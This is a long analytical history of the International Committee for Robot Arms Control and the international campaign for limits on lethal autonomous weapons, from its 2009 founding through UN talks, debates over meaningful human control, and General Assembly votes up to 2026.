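# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the campaign against autonomous weapons: influence and record since 2009

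## 2009 to 2014: ICRAC's founding and the first UN meeting

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a small association of academics and technologists that campaigns for international limits on robot weapons. Four scholars founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009, when governments were not discussing the subject with one another. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva for four days to discuss it. ICRAC had asked for such a discussion and publicly celebrated when it happened. It is hard to say whether ICRAC brought the meeting about, and the political scientists who have studied the episode disagree about who did.

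An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Peter Asaro, one of the four founders, described how such a weapon works in a Carnegie Council interview, *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). Software takes in data from cameras, radar or other sensors, sorts targets from everything else, and triggers a projectile, missile or bomb. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video feed and decides whether to fire. Asaro suggested imagining a drone with software in place of that person. He recalled that the public kept missing this distinction between 2009 and 2012, when "killer robot" made people think of drones first. Some missile-defence systems arguably select and attack their own targets already, but the campaigners mostly don't oppose them because they shoot at missiles and not at people.

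The Geneva meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention), a UN treaty for restricting or banning weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause excessive suffering. Member states add rules for particular weapons through protocols, such as one from the 1990s that bans blinding lasers. The Convention had 117 member states in 2014. By practice they decide only by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Asaro described this as a veto for every state and cited landmines as a warning. The Convention's rules on landmines proved so ineffective that governments had to write a separate treaty.

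Noel Sharkey, the best known of the founders, was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, date his first calls for a "global code of conduct" on such weapons to 2007 and note that he had no earlier experience of advocacy. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, Asaro a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, and Robert Sparrow an ethicist at Monash University in Melbourne. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) write in *Armed military robots* that the four had read each other's papers and found that they shared a worry about autonomous weapons, which had appeared in the US armed forces' planning documents since the early 2000s but which states were not discussing with each other.

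### What the founders asked for in 2009

In their *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC's founders made one request, that the international community "urgently commence a discussion about an arms control regime" for military robots, and listed five topics for that discussion to consider. In May 2014, two days after the Geneva meeting closed, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that ICRAC had fulfilled "the first part" of the statement, and reproduced some of its text.

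| Topic in the 2009 statement | Reproduced in May 2014? |
|---|---|
| The potential of military robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict | Yes |
| A ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because machines should not make the decision to kill people | The ban, yes; the clause about machines and killing, no |
| Limits on the range and armament of remotely operated systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states | No |
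| A ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems | No |
| A ban on developing, deploying and using robot weapons in space | No |

Sharkey ended the list after the second topic, with a full stop where the original has a semicolon, and gave no sign that it continued. Only one of the five topics in the 2009 text is specific to autonomous weapons, but a reader who had never seen that text would take ICRAC for a group concerned with nothing else. The founders had a broad arms control agenda and also objected to drones with human pilots, because these might make war easier to start. Sharkey acknowledged that work remained by writing "the first part", but the remaining work he named in the post was a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it) against fully autonomous weapons. He did not include work on drones, nuclear arms or space.

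### From Berlin to Geneva

ICRAC's first large undertaking was a workshop in Berlin in autumn 2010, funded by the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The resulting statement is dated October, but the founders later gave the month as September. A *New York Times* report of 27 November places the meeting in the previous month, so October is probably right.

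The Berlin participants went further than the four founders. They wanted limits on the number, endurance and minimum size of remotely operated systems, as well as on their range and payload. They also held that at least one human must be "personally responsible and legally accountable" for every decision to use force. This resembles what campaigners later called meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand and direct each use of force well enough to be responsible for it. The text allowed for exceptions where automation was long established or where it protected people from immediate threats.

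A majority voted for the document, and 21 people signed it. Others disagreed with its wording or with the ethics and political strategy behind it, and some could not sign because of where they worked. Sixteen of the signatories gave a university as their affiliation. Nobody signed on behalf of Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or any of the organisations that had won the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

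Those organisations had already heard about the subject and turned it down. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was studying them at the time. With funding from the US National Science Foundation, Carpenter followed several causes whose supporters were trying to get the big humanitarian groups to take them up. As part of this research, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues asked focus groups of practitioners how leading organisations choose what to work on (*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, 2014). For autonomous weapons, Carpenter also interviewed advocacy elites, the people who run campaigns at influential organisations, and attended key campaign events as a participant observer (*Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, 2016).

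In 2009, Carpenter wrote on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, many senior people in mainstream disarmament organisations met the question with bemusement. They had two reasons. Nobody had yet built or deployed the weapons, and civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats already. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. The refusals make sense in light of how such organisations pick causes. In E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes*, the reviewer lists what she found to help an issue's chances, and an obviously vulnerable victim and an obviously guilty perpetrator come near the top. Autonomous weapons had neither. As late as spring 2011, by Carpenter's count, no non-governmental organisation had them formally on its agenda. (She evidently counts ICRAC as a group of academics. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*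 she also has ICRAC raising the alarm since 2004, five years before it existed; elsewhere she writes of individual scholars, which must be what she means.)

In September 2011 the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, spoke in San Remo about new military technologies and the laws of war. Carpenter treats the speech as the first turning point, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the text as mild. Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones first. His concern about automated weapons was whether their sensors and programming would let them tell civilians from combatants. He did not call for a ban, and he said the audience should "also look at their possible advantages" in sparing civilians. Still, the subject appeared in an internal Human Rights Watch planning memo the next month. Mary Wareham, who worked on the issue there and later coordinated the campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni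 and Breen that the memo then circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". The speech may have made the topic respectable, but it did not lead to quick action.

Article 36, a small group that Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash had set up in 2011, publicly called for a ban on autonomous weapons on 5 March 2012. Both men were veterans of the campaign against cluster munitions. Moyes had wanted to work on autonomous weapons as early as 2008 but had found little support from his employer at the time; the ICRAC founders remember an early approach from him. In February 2012, Altmann and colleagues write, Human Rights Watch staff came to ICRAC to ask how the concerns about autonomous weapons related to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

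Accounts of the coalition's founding differ. The ICRAC founders describe a meeting in New York in October 2012 at which they, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the scientists' organisation Pugwash decided to campaign together for a treaty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, citing a 2017 interview with Wareham, date the decision to 17 November, list seven organisations that do not include ICRAC, and say Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey to join afterwards. But Wareham's foreword to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) gives October and lists ICRAC among seven co-founders, and the ICRAC founders wrote their account within a year of the event. There may well have been two meetings, but ICRAC's place among the founding members looks secure either way.

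On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard's human rights clinic that called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. It argued mainly that machines lack the human judgement that the laws of war require. A second concern, as Human Rights Watch (2020) later summarised it, was that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons three days after the report, by the founders' reckoning. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013. ICRAC sat on its steering committee and in the same year gathered scientists' signatures for a ban.

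Christof Heyns, an independent expert, reported to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva as special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns's report, due before the Council on 29 May 2013, asked it to call on every state to adopt a national moratorium on activities including testing, producing, transferring and using autonomous weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner’s Kit* (2019), states first discussed the matter at that Council session. They then put it on the Convention's programme of work. The subject also came up in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, but the Convention became the main venue, as Sauer notes in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016).

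The meeting of 13 to 16 May 2014 was an informal gathering of experts with no power to negotiate. Two of ICRAC's founders spoke on the main programme. Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who thinks autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties, on whether a machine could comply with the laws of war. Sharkey also proposed that delegates stop arguing about degrees of autonomy and ask how much control humans keep. Asaro spoke on the morality of letting a machine decide to kill. Other ICRAC members read statements every day and took part in three lunchtime events for the delegations.

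According to Sharkey, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom stressed meaningful human control, while the United States preferred the word "appropriate". He reported that no country argued vigorously for the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of them as desirable. Only five countries asked for a ban. Twenty-four spoke on what to do next and none objected to continuing, which mattered most because decisions required consensus. The member states still had to agree on a new mandate that November.

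### Who put it on the agenda

Carpenter gives most of the credit to gatekeepers, a theory she had worked out before any campaign existed. In *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter (2011) compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had attracted international bans, with depleted uranium munitions and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were ignoring. She argued that an important part of the difference was whether the best-connected organisations in the field had decided to take up the cause. Neither states nor the enthusiasts who first raise an issue make that decision. For weapons, the most important of these organisations were Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross.

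*Losing Humanity* then came close to testing her theory. On the day it came out, she called it a watershed on Duck of Minerva and predicted that the issue would move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. She wrote that Human Rights Watch brought credibility and that a full report showed it was committing real resources. It had also narrowed the subject by separating autonomous weapons from drones and by resting the case mainly on the protection of civilians. Eighteen months later, 87 governments were discussing autonomous weapons. One case cannot establish a theory, but she had published her prediction before the outcome was known.

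A reader who signed as Mark objected to the smaller version in a reply under her post. He argued that the case for a ban should not depend on guesses about what machines will never be able to do, since under some conditions autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. He wanted the argument to rest on the wider threat to humanity and wanted restrictions on drones as well, which is much closer to the 2009 agenda.

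Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, and her co-author Breen think that Carpenter overrates the big organisations. They compared six disarmament campaigns since 1992 by mapping links between member organisations' websites, interviewing campaigners and tracing careers, partly through LinkedIn profiles. They found the same few people in senior roles, often with a different employer each time. These "issue-professionals", as they call them, had skills and contacts suited to humanitarian weapons bans, and when one campaign wound down they looked for another. The treaty on cluster munitions came into force in August 2010, which freed many of them. On this account, Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons when it did partly to keep Article 36 from defining the issue first.

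Of the eight organisations on the first steering committee, seven had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had, so the overlap of people is hard to dispute. The motive is less certain, and the dates do not fit it well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that Human Rights Watch acted soon after Article 36's public call of 5 March 2012. But if the ICRAC founders remember correctly, Human Rights Watch staff had come to them the month before, so the public call cannot have prompted that approach. The staff may still have known what their old colleagues were planning.

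The two authors also write that ICRAC wanted regulation and that the professionals replaced this with a ban because bans were what they knew how to campaign for. This is wrong about autonomous weapons, which both the 2009 statement and the Berlin text propose to prohibit. Their thesis does explain rather well why the professionals left out the rest of ICRAC's programme, the limits on drones and the bans on nuclear-armed and space robots. Wareham told the authors in 2017, "We don't do arms control. What we do is humanitarian disarmament."

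The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. In *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter had herself expected Article 36, which sat between several networks, to be able to start campaigns on neglected weapons. The accounts hardly differ on ICRAC. In both, the idea comes from academics outside the disarmament world who could not get it onto the agenda alone. Carpenter describes such people as "always necessary" but rarely sufficient.

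The founders' own history, from June 2013, fits this account better than one might expect from an interested party. They write that Moyes and Human Rights Watch each approached ICRAC, and that the debate "shifted into a new gear" only after *Losing Humanity* and the Pentagon's directive. Governments seem to take a similar view. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society, in the form of the coalition, with getting weapon autonomy into the UN's arms control talks. Sauer signed the Berlin Statement, so he is not a neutral witness, but the credit he and Rosert report goes to the coalition as a whole.

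Sharkey's announcement of May 2014 is right about the outcome but gives ICRAC too much credit for it. States had begun the discussion that ICRAC asked for, on one of the kinds of weapon it had named. But in the 38 months between the Sheffield meeting and *Losing Humanity*, ICRAC had not brought the subject before any UN body. When Human Rights Watch approached it in February 2012, ICRAC had several years' head start on the technical and ethical arguments, and two of its founders were still making those arguments as speakers at the UN meeting in Geneva.

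## 2014 to 2021: ICRAC in the Geneva talks and the dispute over strategy

After May 2014, states held two more informal meetings of experts in Geneva, in 2015 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, a body of state delegates that first met in November 2017. The group could discuss autonomous weapons and report back, but it had no mandate to negotiate. Outside organisations could speak and hand out papers, and ICRAC often did both. For the 2015 meeting, it wrote delegates a memorandum on ten problems that the weapons posed for global security. Its members also read statements from the floor, wrote working papers and spoke at side events. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* describes one such event, where Sharkey appeared with Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch.

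Some of this work was to keep the talks on their subject. In a statement Sharkey read on 10 April 2018, ICRAC (2018) warned delegates against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI". The next day ICRAC told them that labels such as "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" were too crude to describe how people control weapons.

### The case against the weapons, and Arkin's reply

ICRAC's legal argument starts from duties that the laws of war already impose. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military gain, and must take feasible precautions. In an ICRAC working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a machine could fulfil these duties as well as a competent and conscientious soldier only if researchers first solved many deep problems in AI and robotics.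 They add that systems built by machine learning sometimes make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily avoid. As *Losing Humanity* had warned, everyone involved might escape liability if such a mistake killed civilians, because prosecutors might be unable to prove the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. Sparrow had described this gap in responsibility in 2007, before ICRAC existed.

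The argument from dignity would still apply to a machine that never made mistakes. Asaro made it in 2012, and Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a person facing death at human hands can at least appeal to the attacker's humanity, while using a machine rules this out in advance. They apply the argument to soldiers as well as civilians. One difficulty is that someone under artillery fire has nobody to appeal to either. ICRAC's members can answer that a person did decide to fire the shell at that place, but then the argument depends on how close to the killing the human decision has to be.

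Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, also an ICRAC member, set out the escalation argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. If two hostile forces rely on autonomous systems, those systems may react to each other faster than people can intervene, and a misread signal could start or widen a war. Each side also has a reason to automate further, for fear of being slower. This argument is the closest to the arms control programme of 2009, and it gives military powers a self-interested reason to accept limits. It received the least attention, as Altmann and Sauer themselves complained, and the wider coalition campaigned mainly on law and ethics.

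Arkin, Sharkey's opponent in the 2014 debate, compares robots with ordinary soldiers, who get frightened and angry, and some of whom take revenge. He argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of a target. He thinks machines might one day obey the laws of war better than people do, though he does not promise perfect obedience, and in 2009 he limited the idea to "very narrow tactical situations". US diplomats argued similarly in Geneva in 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

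ICRAC's members answer Arkin partly on factual grounds. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that his own book lists "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve first. They also want new technology to improve what soldiers know about a target, which suggests that comparing a robot alone with a soldier who has the same sensors would be fairer than Arkin's comparison. Their remaining argument is about dignity and does not depend on how accurate the machines are. The factual answer was reasonable when they gave it, but it weakens as software improves. Arkin's claim was a forecast about machines that nobody had yet built.

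### Meaningful human control

In April 2013 the British group Article 36, not ICRAC, put into circulation the phrase that came to dominate the talks, "meaningful human control". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) calls for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under such control. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, says the group coined the phrase, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave it the same credit in 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini found an earlier use, in a 2001 article on future warfare by T. K. Adams, but they still credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate.

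ICRAC has a weaker claim to the idea behind the words. Its 2010 Berlin Statement had already demanded a responsible person for every use of force, and UNIDIR cites it before discussing Article 36. Article 36's staff also belonged to ICRAC, according to the 2013 paper.

Moyes argues that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to is not really in control. Something more is therefore needed, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for the requirement that states have to define. The term's vagueness helped at first because governments could discuss the human role without agreeing on what autonomy is.

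ICRAC did its most original work in filling that gap. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) starts from the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. People who reason automatically suppress doubt, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, for example, because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey therefore grades human control in five levels, according to how much room each leaves for deliberation. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted these levels with small changes but reached different conclusions.

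| Level | Who does what | Sharkey (2018) | Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person chooses the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time and attention | Normal rule |
| 3 | A program chooses and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Exception for pre-planned targets, or for places without civilians |
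| 4 | A program chooses and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Exception for purely defensive systems |
| 5 | A program chooses and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 is an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. His evidence against level 4 is that American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003 (he gives the year as 2004), killing three airmen. He concludes that an operator needs full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, the ability to react to changes, an active part in the thinking, time to deliberate, and a quick way to call off the attack.

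Much ordinary bombing would fail that test. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces select targets, observes that a fighter pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye and that other people do much of the finding and tracking. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. The Dutch government had proposed to count the commander's planning as control. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this for targets that planners know in advance, but not for a weapon that looks for targets of opportunity among civilians.

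They propose to stop looking for a single standard. Human control has to catch failures before they hurt civilians, keep somebody legally answerable, and leave decisions over life to a moral agent. Levels 1 and 2 would be the rule, and states would agree on exceptions in "if-then" form. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or swarming, are reasons for more control.

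A treaty on these lines would have sections on training, design and use. Designers would have to build systems that can explain their recommendations to operators. The two authors admit that deep neural networks mostly could not do this in 2019, and they regard weapons that fail the requirement as incompatible with meaningful control. To check compliance, they borrow a proposal from a 2013 ICRAC paper by Mark Gubrud and Altmann, under which states would keep records of each engagement and show them to a treaty organisation if there were good evidence of a violation.

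The exception for defensive systems helps because Sharkey's verdicts, read literally, rule out Israel's Iron Dome and similar shields against rockets, which the campaigners mostly do not oppose. The exception at level 3 is harder to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an operator simply approve strikes on pre-planned targets, since people have already chosen the targets and the operator need only check that nothing has changed. But the operators Cummings studied did badly at this sort of task, noticing when the computer was wrong.

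### The grading applied to one missile

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the British Brimstone missile, which can attack in several ways. If a person marks one vehicle with a laser, control is at level 1. Missiles of this general kind can also be fired in a salvo at a particular line of tanks and divide the targets among themselves. Each missile then picks its own tank, which looks like level 5, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still call it level 1 because a person chose that line of tanks.

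When an operator draws a box on the map and sends a Brimstone missile to search it, nobody chooses which vehicle the missile hits. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must have good reason to think there are enemy vehicles in the box, or the shot is wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and refuse to make an exception for it. Sharkey's conditions lead to the same answer, because the operator cannot assess the particular vehicle or react if a bus drives into the box.

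If engineers added a video link and required the operator to approve the target the missile selected, the system would be at level 3. Sharkey would still reject it, while Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept it in an empty desert but not in a town.

The Royal Air Force faced a version of this question with its early Brimstone missile, which worked only in autonomous mode. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the RAF asked for laser guidance that would let a person select the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even the users of such weapons doubt that offensive autonomy is acceptable. But the case involves only one air force in one counter-insurgency, and commanders facing massed tanks might write different rules.

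### The guiding principles and the 2021 review conference

In November 2019 the Convention's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. The one nearest to ICRAC's position requires that people keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another, which the expert group added that August, states that the right kind and amount of human involvement depends on the operational context and the weapon. The list does not include the phrase "meaningful human control" or any duty to have a person choose or approve each target. A government could plausibly field a level 5 weapon under these principles as long as a commander answered for it.

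The August addition resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of varying the level of control with the circumstances. But Asaro (2019), in *ICRAC Releases New Report on Meaningful Human Control*, announced their paper on 20 August, as the expert group's two-day session opened, which left little time for it to influence anybody. The United States had also told the group a year earlier that no single level of human judgment suits every context, though it drew a very different conclusion from this. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) defends a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons that make some targeting decisions. If one paper inspired the new principle, it was more likely the American one.

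Many others were asking for human control by then. The Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) insists on it, and Human Rights Watch reported that almost every state that spoke in April 2018 stressed it. These documents are good evidence that governments agreed with ICRAC on a general point, but not that ICRAC persuaded them. Evidence of persuasion would be a delegation that changed its position and cited an ICRAC paper, or a draft text built on Sharkey's levels. The principles contain nothing from those levels.

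That general agreement did not lead to negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in August 2018, and in May 2021 the Red Cross called for new binding rules. Many states wanted the Convention's Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, to adopt such a mandate. The United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct, and Russia and India also opposed binding rules. Because the conference decided by consensus, their opposition was enough to block the mandate. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and work out possible measures, again by consensus.

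### Was the strategy wrong?

Elvira Rosert and Sauer had already argued, in 2020, that the coalition was using the wrong strategy. They compared its campaign with two that had succeeded, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, and divided campaigners' work into three parts: how they present the issue, how they win over other actors, and which institution they work through.

| | Blinding lasers (banned 1995) | Landmines (banned 1997) | Autonomous weapons (to 2020) |
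|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | One injury that everybody can imagine | Photographs of victims, hospital data, doubts about military value | No characteristic injury and no clear category of weapon |
| Actors | Red Cross expert meetings; the US changed sides | Over a thousand organisations; Canada led | A broad coalition, but no leading state |
| Institution | The Convention | Separate talks, with two-thirds voting as a fallback | The Convention, by consensus |

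Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with how the coalition dealt with other actors, but argued that it copied the rest of its strategy from campaigns against different kinds of weapons. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so it is unclear what a ban on a category of weapons would cover. The claim that machines cannot recognise civilians might also become obsolete. They recommended that the coalition lead with human dignity, ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, and stay within the Convention while pressing for a vote, since the Convention's text does not strictly require consensus.

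Sauer is a member of ICRAC, so his criticism comes from within the group. Sharkey thanks him for comments on the 2018 guidelines, and the two co-wrote *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, 2018), a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation that proposed a framework for meaningful human control. The advice to put human control first is therefore not independent support for ICRAC's approach.

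The comparison cannot show which factors mattered most, as Rosert and Sauer partly concede, because both earlier campaigns succeeded and there is no failed one to compare them with. Blinding lasers also had little military value, whereas armed forces expect a great deal from autonomy, and changing the campaign's message would not remove that difference. A majority vote might have bypassed the objections of December 2021, but it would not have made the objectors join a treaty.

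Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work* (*AI & Society*), go further and doubt that strongly stigmatizing a weapon is always the best route to a ban. They argue that the campaign drew in so many scientists, officials and journalists that it lost control of its message, and that it tied the issue to so many other fears, from weapons of mass destruction to racist algorithms, that the threat became vague. Some of their examples come from ICRAC members. Sharkey defined the weapons by their ability to attack targets, Asaro specified potentially lethal force, and Sparrow imagined a sophisticated artificial intelligence in charge, though he wrote that in 2007, before ICRAC was founded. Opponents made use of the confusion. China said in 2018 that the weapons lacked an agreed definition, and in 2020 a US official, Christopher Ford, mocked the campaigners' imagery of "Skynet",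 the computer network in the *Terminator* films.

This shows that opponents found vagueness useful. A sharper definition might not have changed their position, since states with large weapons programmes had other reasons to refuse. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that campaigners tried to get rid of the Terminator comparison and that journalists kept bringing it back. The name "killer robots" also seemed to matter little to the public. In a US survey reported on Duck of Minerva, 500 people answered a question about "killer robots" and another 500 answered the same question about "autonomous weapons", with almost no difference in their views. The survey did not cover diplomats. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest instead a calmer debate among experts with a more modest aim, but the Geneva talks had already largely taken that form and had produced the guiding principles.

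Campaigners had defended their approach before either study appeared. In March 2019 the coalition blamed a minority of states for the delay and said that a stigma was already forming around weapons without meaningful human control. By 2021 it had also moved somewhat closer to what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Stop Killer Robots (2021) still demanded a prohibition on all systems that use sensors to target people, but as one of three parts of a treaty meant to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. At the review conference that December, a few governments were able to prevent a mandate, which supported the coalition's complaint about a minority. The campaigners said less about how they would change those governments' minds.

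## 2022 to 2026: more support from states, but no treaty

Far more states wanted international rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026 than in May 2014, but the published counts measure different things. The table's votes for 2023 to 2025 come from UN records of the General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the 2024 and 2025 resolutions with the same title. Most of the other figures come from Stop Killer Robots or its research arm, Automated Decision Research, which published *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

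| Date | What the figure counts | States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Calling for a ban | 5 | Sharkey |
| December 2023 | Votes on the Assembly's resolution | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | UN record |
| October 2024 | Calling for negotiations on a legally binding instrument | More than 120 | Stop Killer Robots |
| December 2024 | Votes on the Assembly's resolution | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | UN record |
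| December 2025 | Votes on the Assembly's resolution | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | UN record |
| September 2026 | Supporting a legally binding instrument in general | 130 | Automated Decision Research |
| September 2026 | Supporting negotiations on the expert group's draft text | 76 | Automated Decision Research |
| October 2026 | Votes for the Assembly's resolution | 163 for | Stop Killer Robots |
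| November 2026 | Supporting or open to a legally binding instrument, at the review conference | 98 | Stop Killer Robots |

The five states counted in 2014 wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons, while the 98 in the last count were at least open to a treaty that might leave many of these weapons legal, so the two figures do not show that support grew twentyfold. Support also did not fall from 130 to 98 in the autumn of 2026, because the 130 is a running total of every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began. It must include states outside the Convention, which has only 128 parties, several of them opposed to a treaty. That probably explains most of the gap.

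Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty would. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons affirmed that international law applies to them and recognised that new technologies "hold great promise". A government could vote for that without wanting a treaty. In 2024, according to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against that year's resolution. The United States therefore did not vote against it, although it opposed binding rules.

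States also vote on each resolution twice, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. In 2023 Stop Killer Robots counted 164 votes in favour in the committee on 1 November, but the Assembly's total seven weeks later was 152, partly because ten fewer states took part. The figure of 163 votes in October 2026 comes from the coalition, without a UN record to confirm it or a count of votes against. Given the month, this must have been the committee vote. Earlier resolutions received 164, 161 and 156 votes there, so support in the committee hardly changed in three years.

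The number of states ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft did grow quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 of them. Automated Decision Research counted 46 by the end of the year and another 26 in March 2026, when the African members of the Convention made a joint statement. Four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Some of the 76 had still not said that the result should be legally binding, so not all of them are among the 130.

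### From a total ban to two tiers

Over these years, most supporters settled on a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). By June 2026 the Red Cross was telling governments that it aimed to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

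According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), it wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. Rocket defences such as Iron Dome could stay in service under restrictions, which removes an old difficulty with a total ban. This two-tier approach gives up part of what ICRAC's founders asked for in 2009, though Amoroso and Tamburrini had already moved in this direction in their 2019 ICRAC paper.

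The two-tier approach leaves much unresolved. A weapon that attacks trucks does not target people as the Red Cross uses the term, but it kills whoever is driving. States would also have to agree on how well an operator must be able to predict a weapon's effects, and over how large an area and how long a period. Still, a government can accept the two-tier structure before settling these points, which it could never do with a total ban.

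### Why supporters turned to the General Assembly

After the review conference of December 2021, supporters of negotiations had a majority but could not start them under the Convention's consensus rule. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly exploited the rule to block proposals for negotiations. The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote and includes every UN member, even states that had never joined the Convention.

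The move began in 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement in the First Committee. The first resolution followed a year later, and the UN then asked governments and organisations for their views. Many answered that the expert group had made no notable progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The second resolution set up consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported.

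ICRAC played a modest part in this phase. It made written submissions in 2024 and 2025 and delivered statements in May 2025. Its website lists little activity between late 2020 and 2024, though its members may have been advising delegations or working through the coalition in ways the site does not record. Still, governments and the wider coalition seem to have driven the push for resolutions in New York. The AP, Reuters and AFP news reports on the 2026 review conference quote several campaigners but do not mention ICRAC.

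The Assembly's first resolution may have put some pressure on reluctant states in Geneva. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the committee vote, the Convention's parties gave the expert group up to 20 more days of meetings to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". This task was more specific than the group's earlier one, but the parties did not authorise negotiations. The timing fits the idea that the resolution influenced them, though they had to renew the group's mandate at about that time anyway.

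Supporters did not use their majority to start treaty talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to make negotiating a treaty in 2026 their explicit goal. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, instead asked the Convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots was disappointed. The states that had gone to the Assembly to escape the Convention's consensus rule had returned the decision to the Convention.

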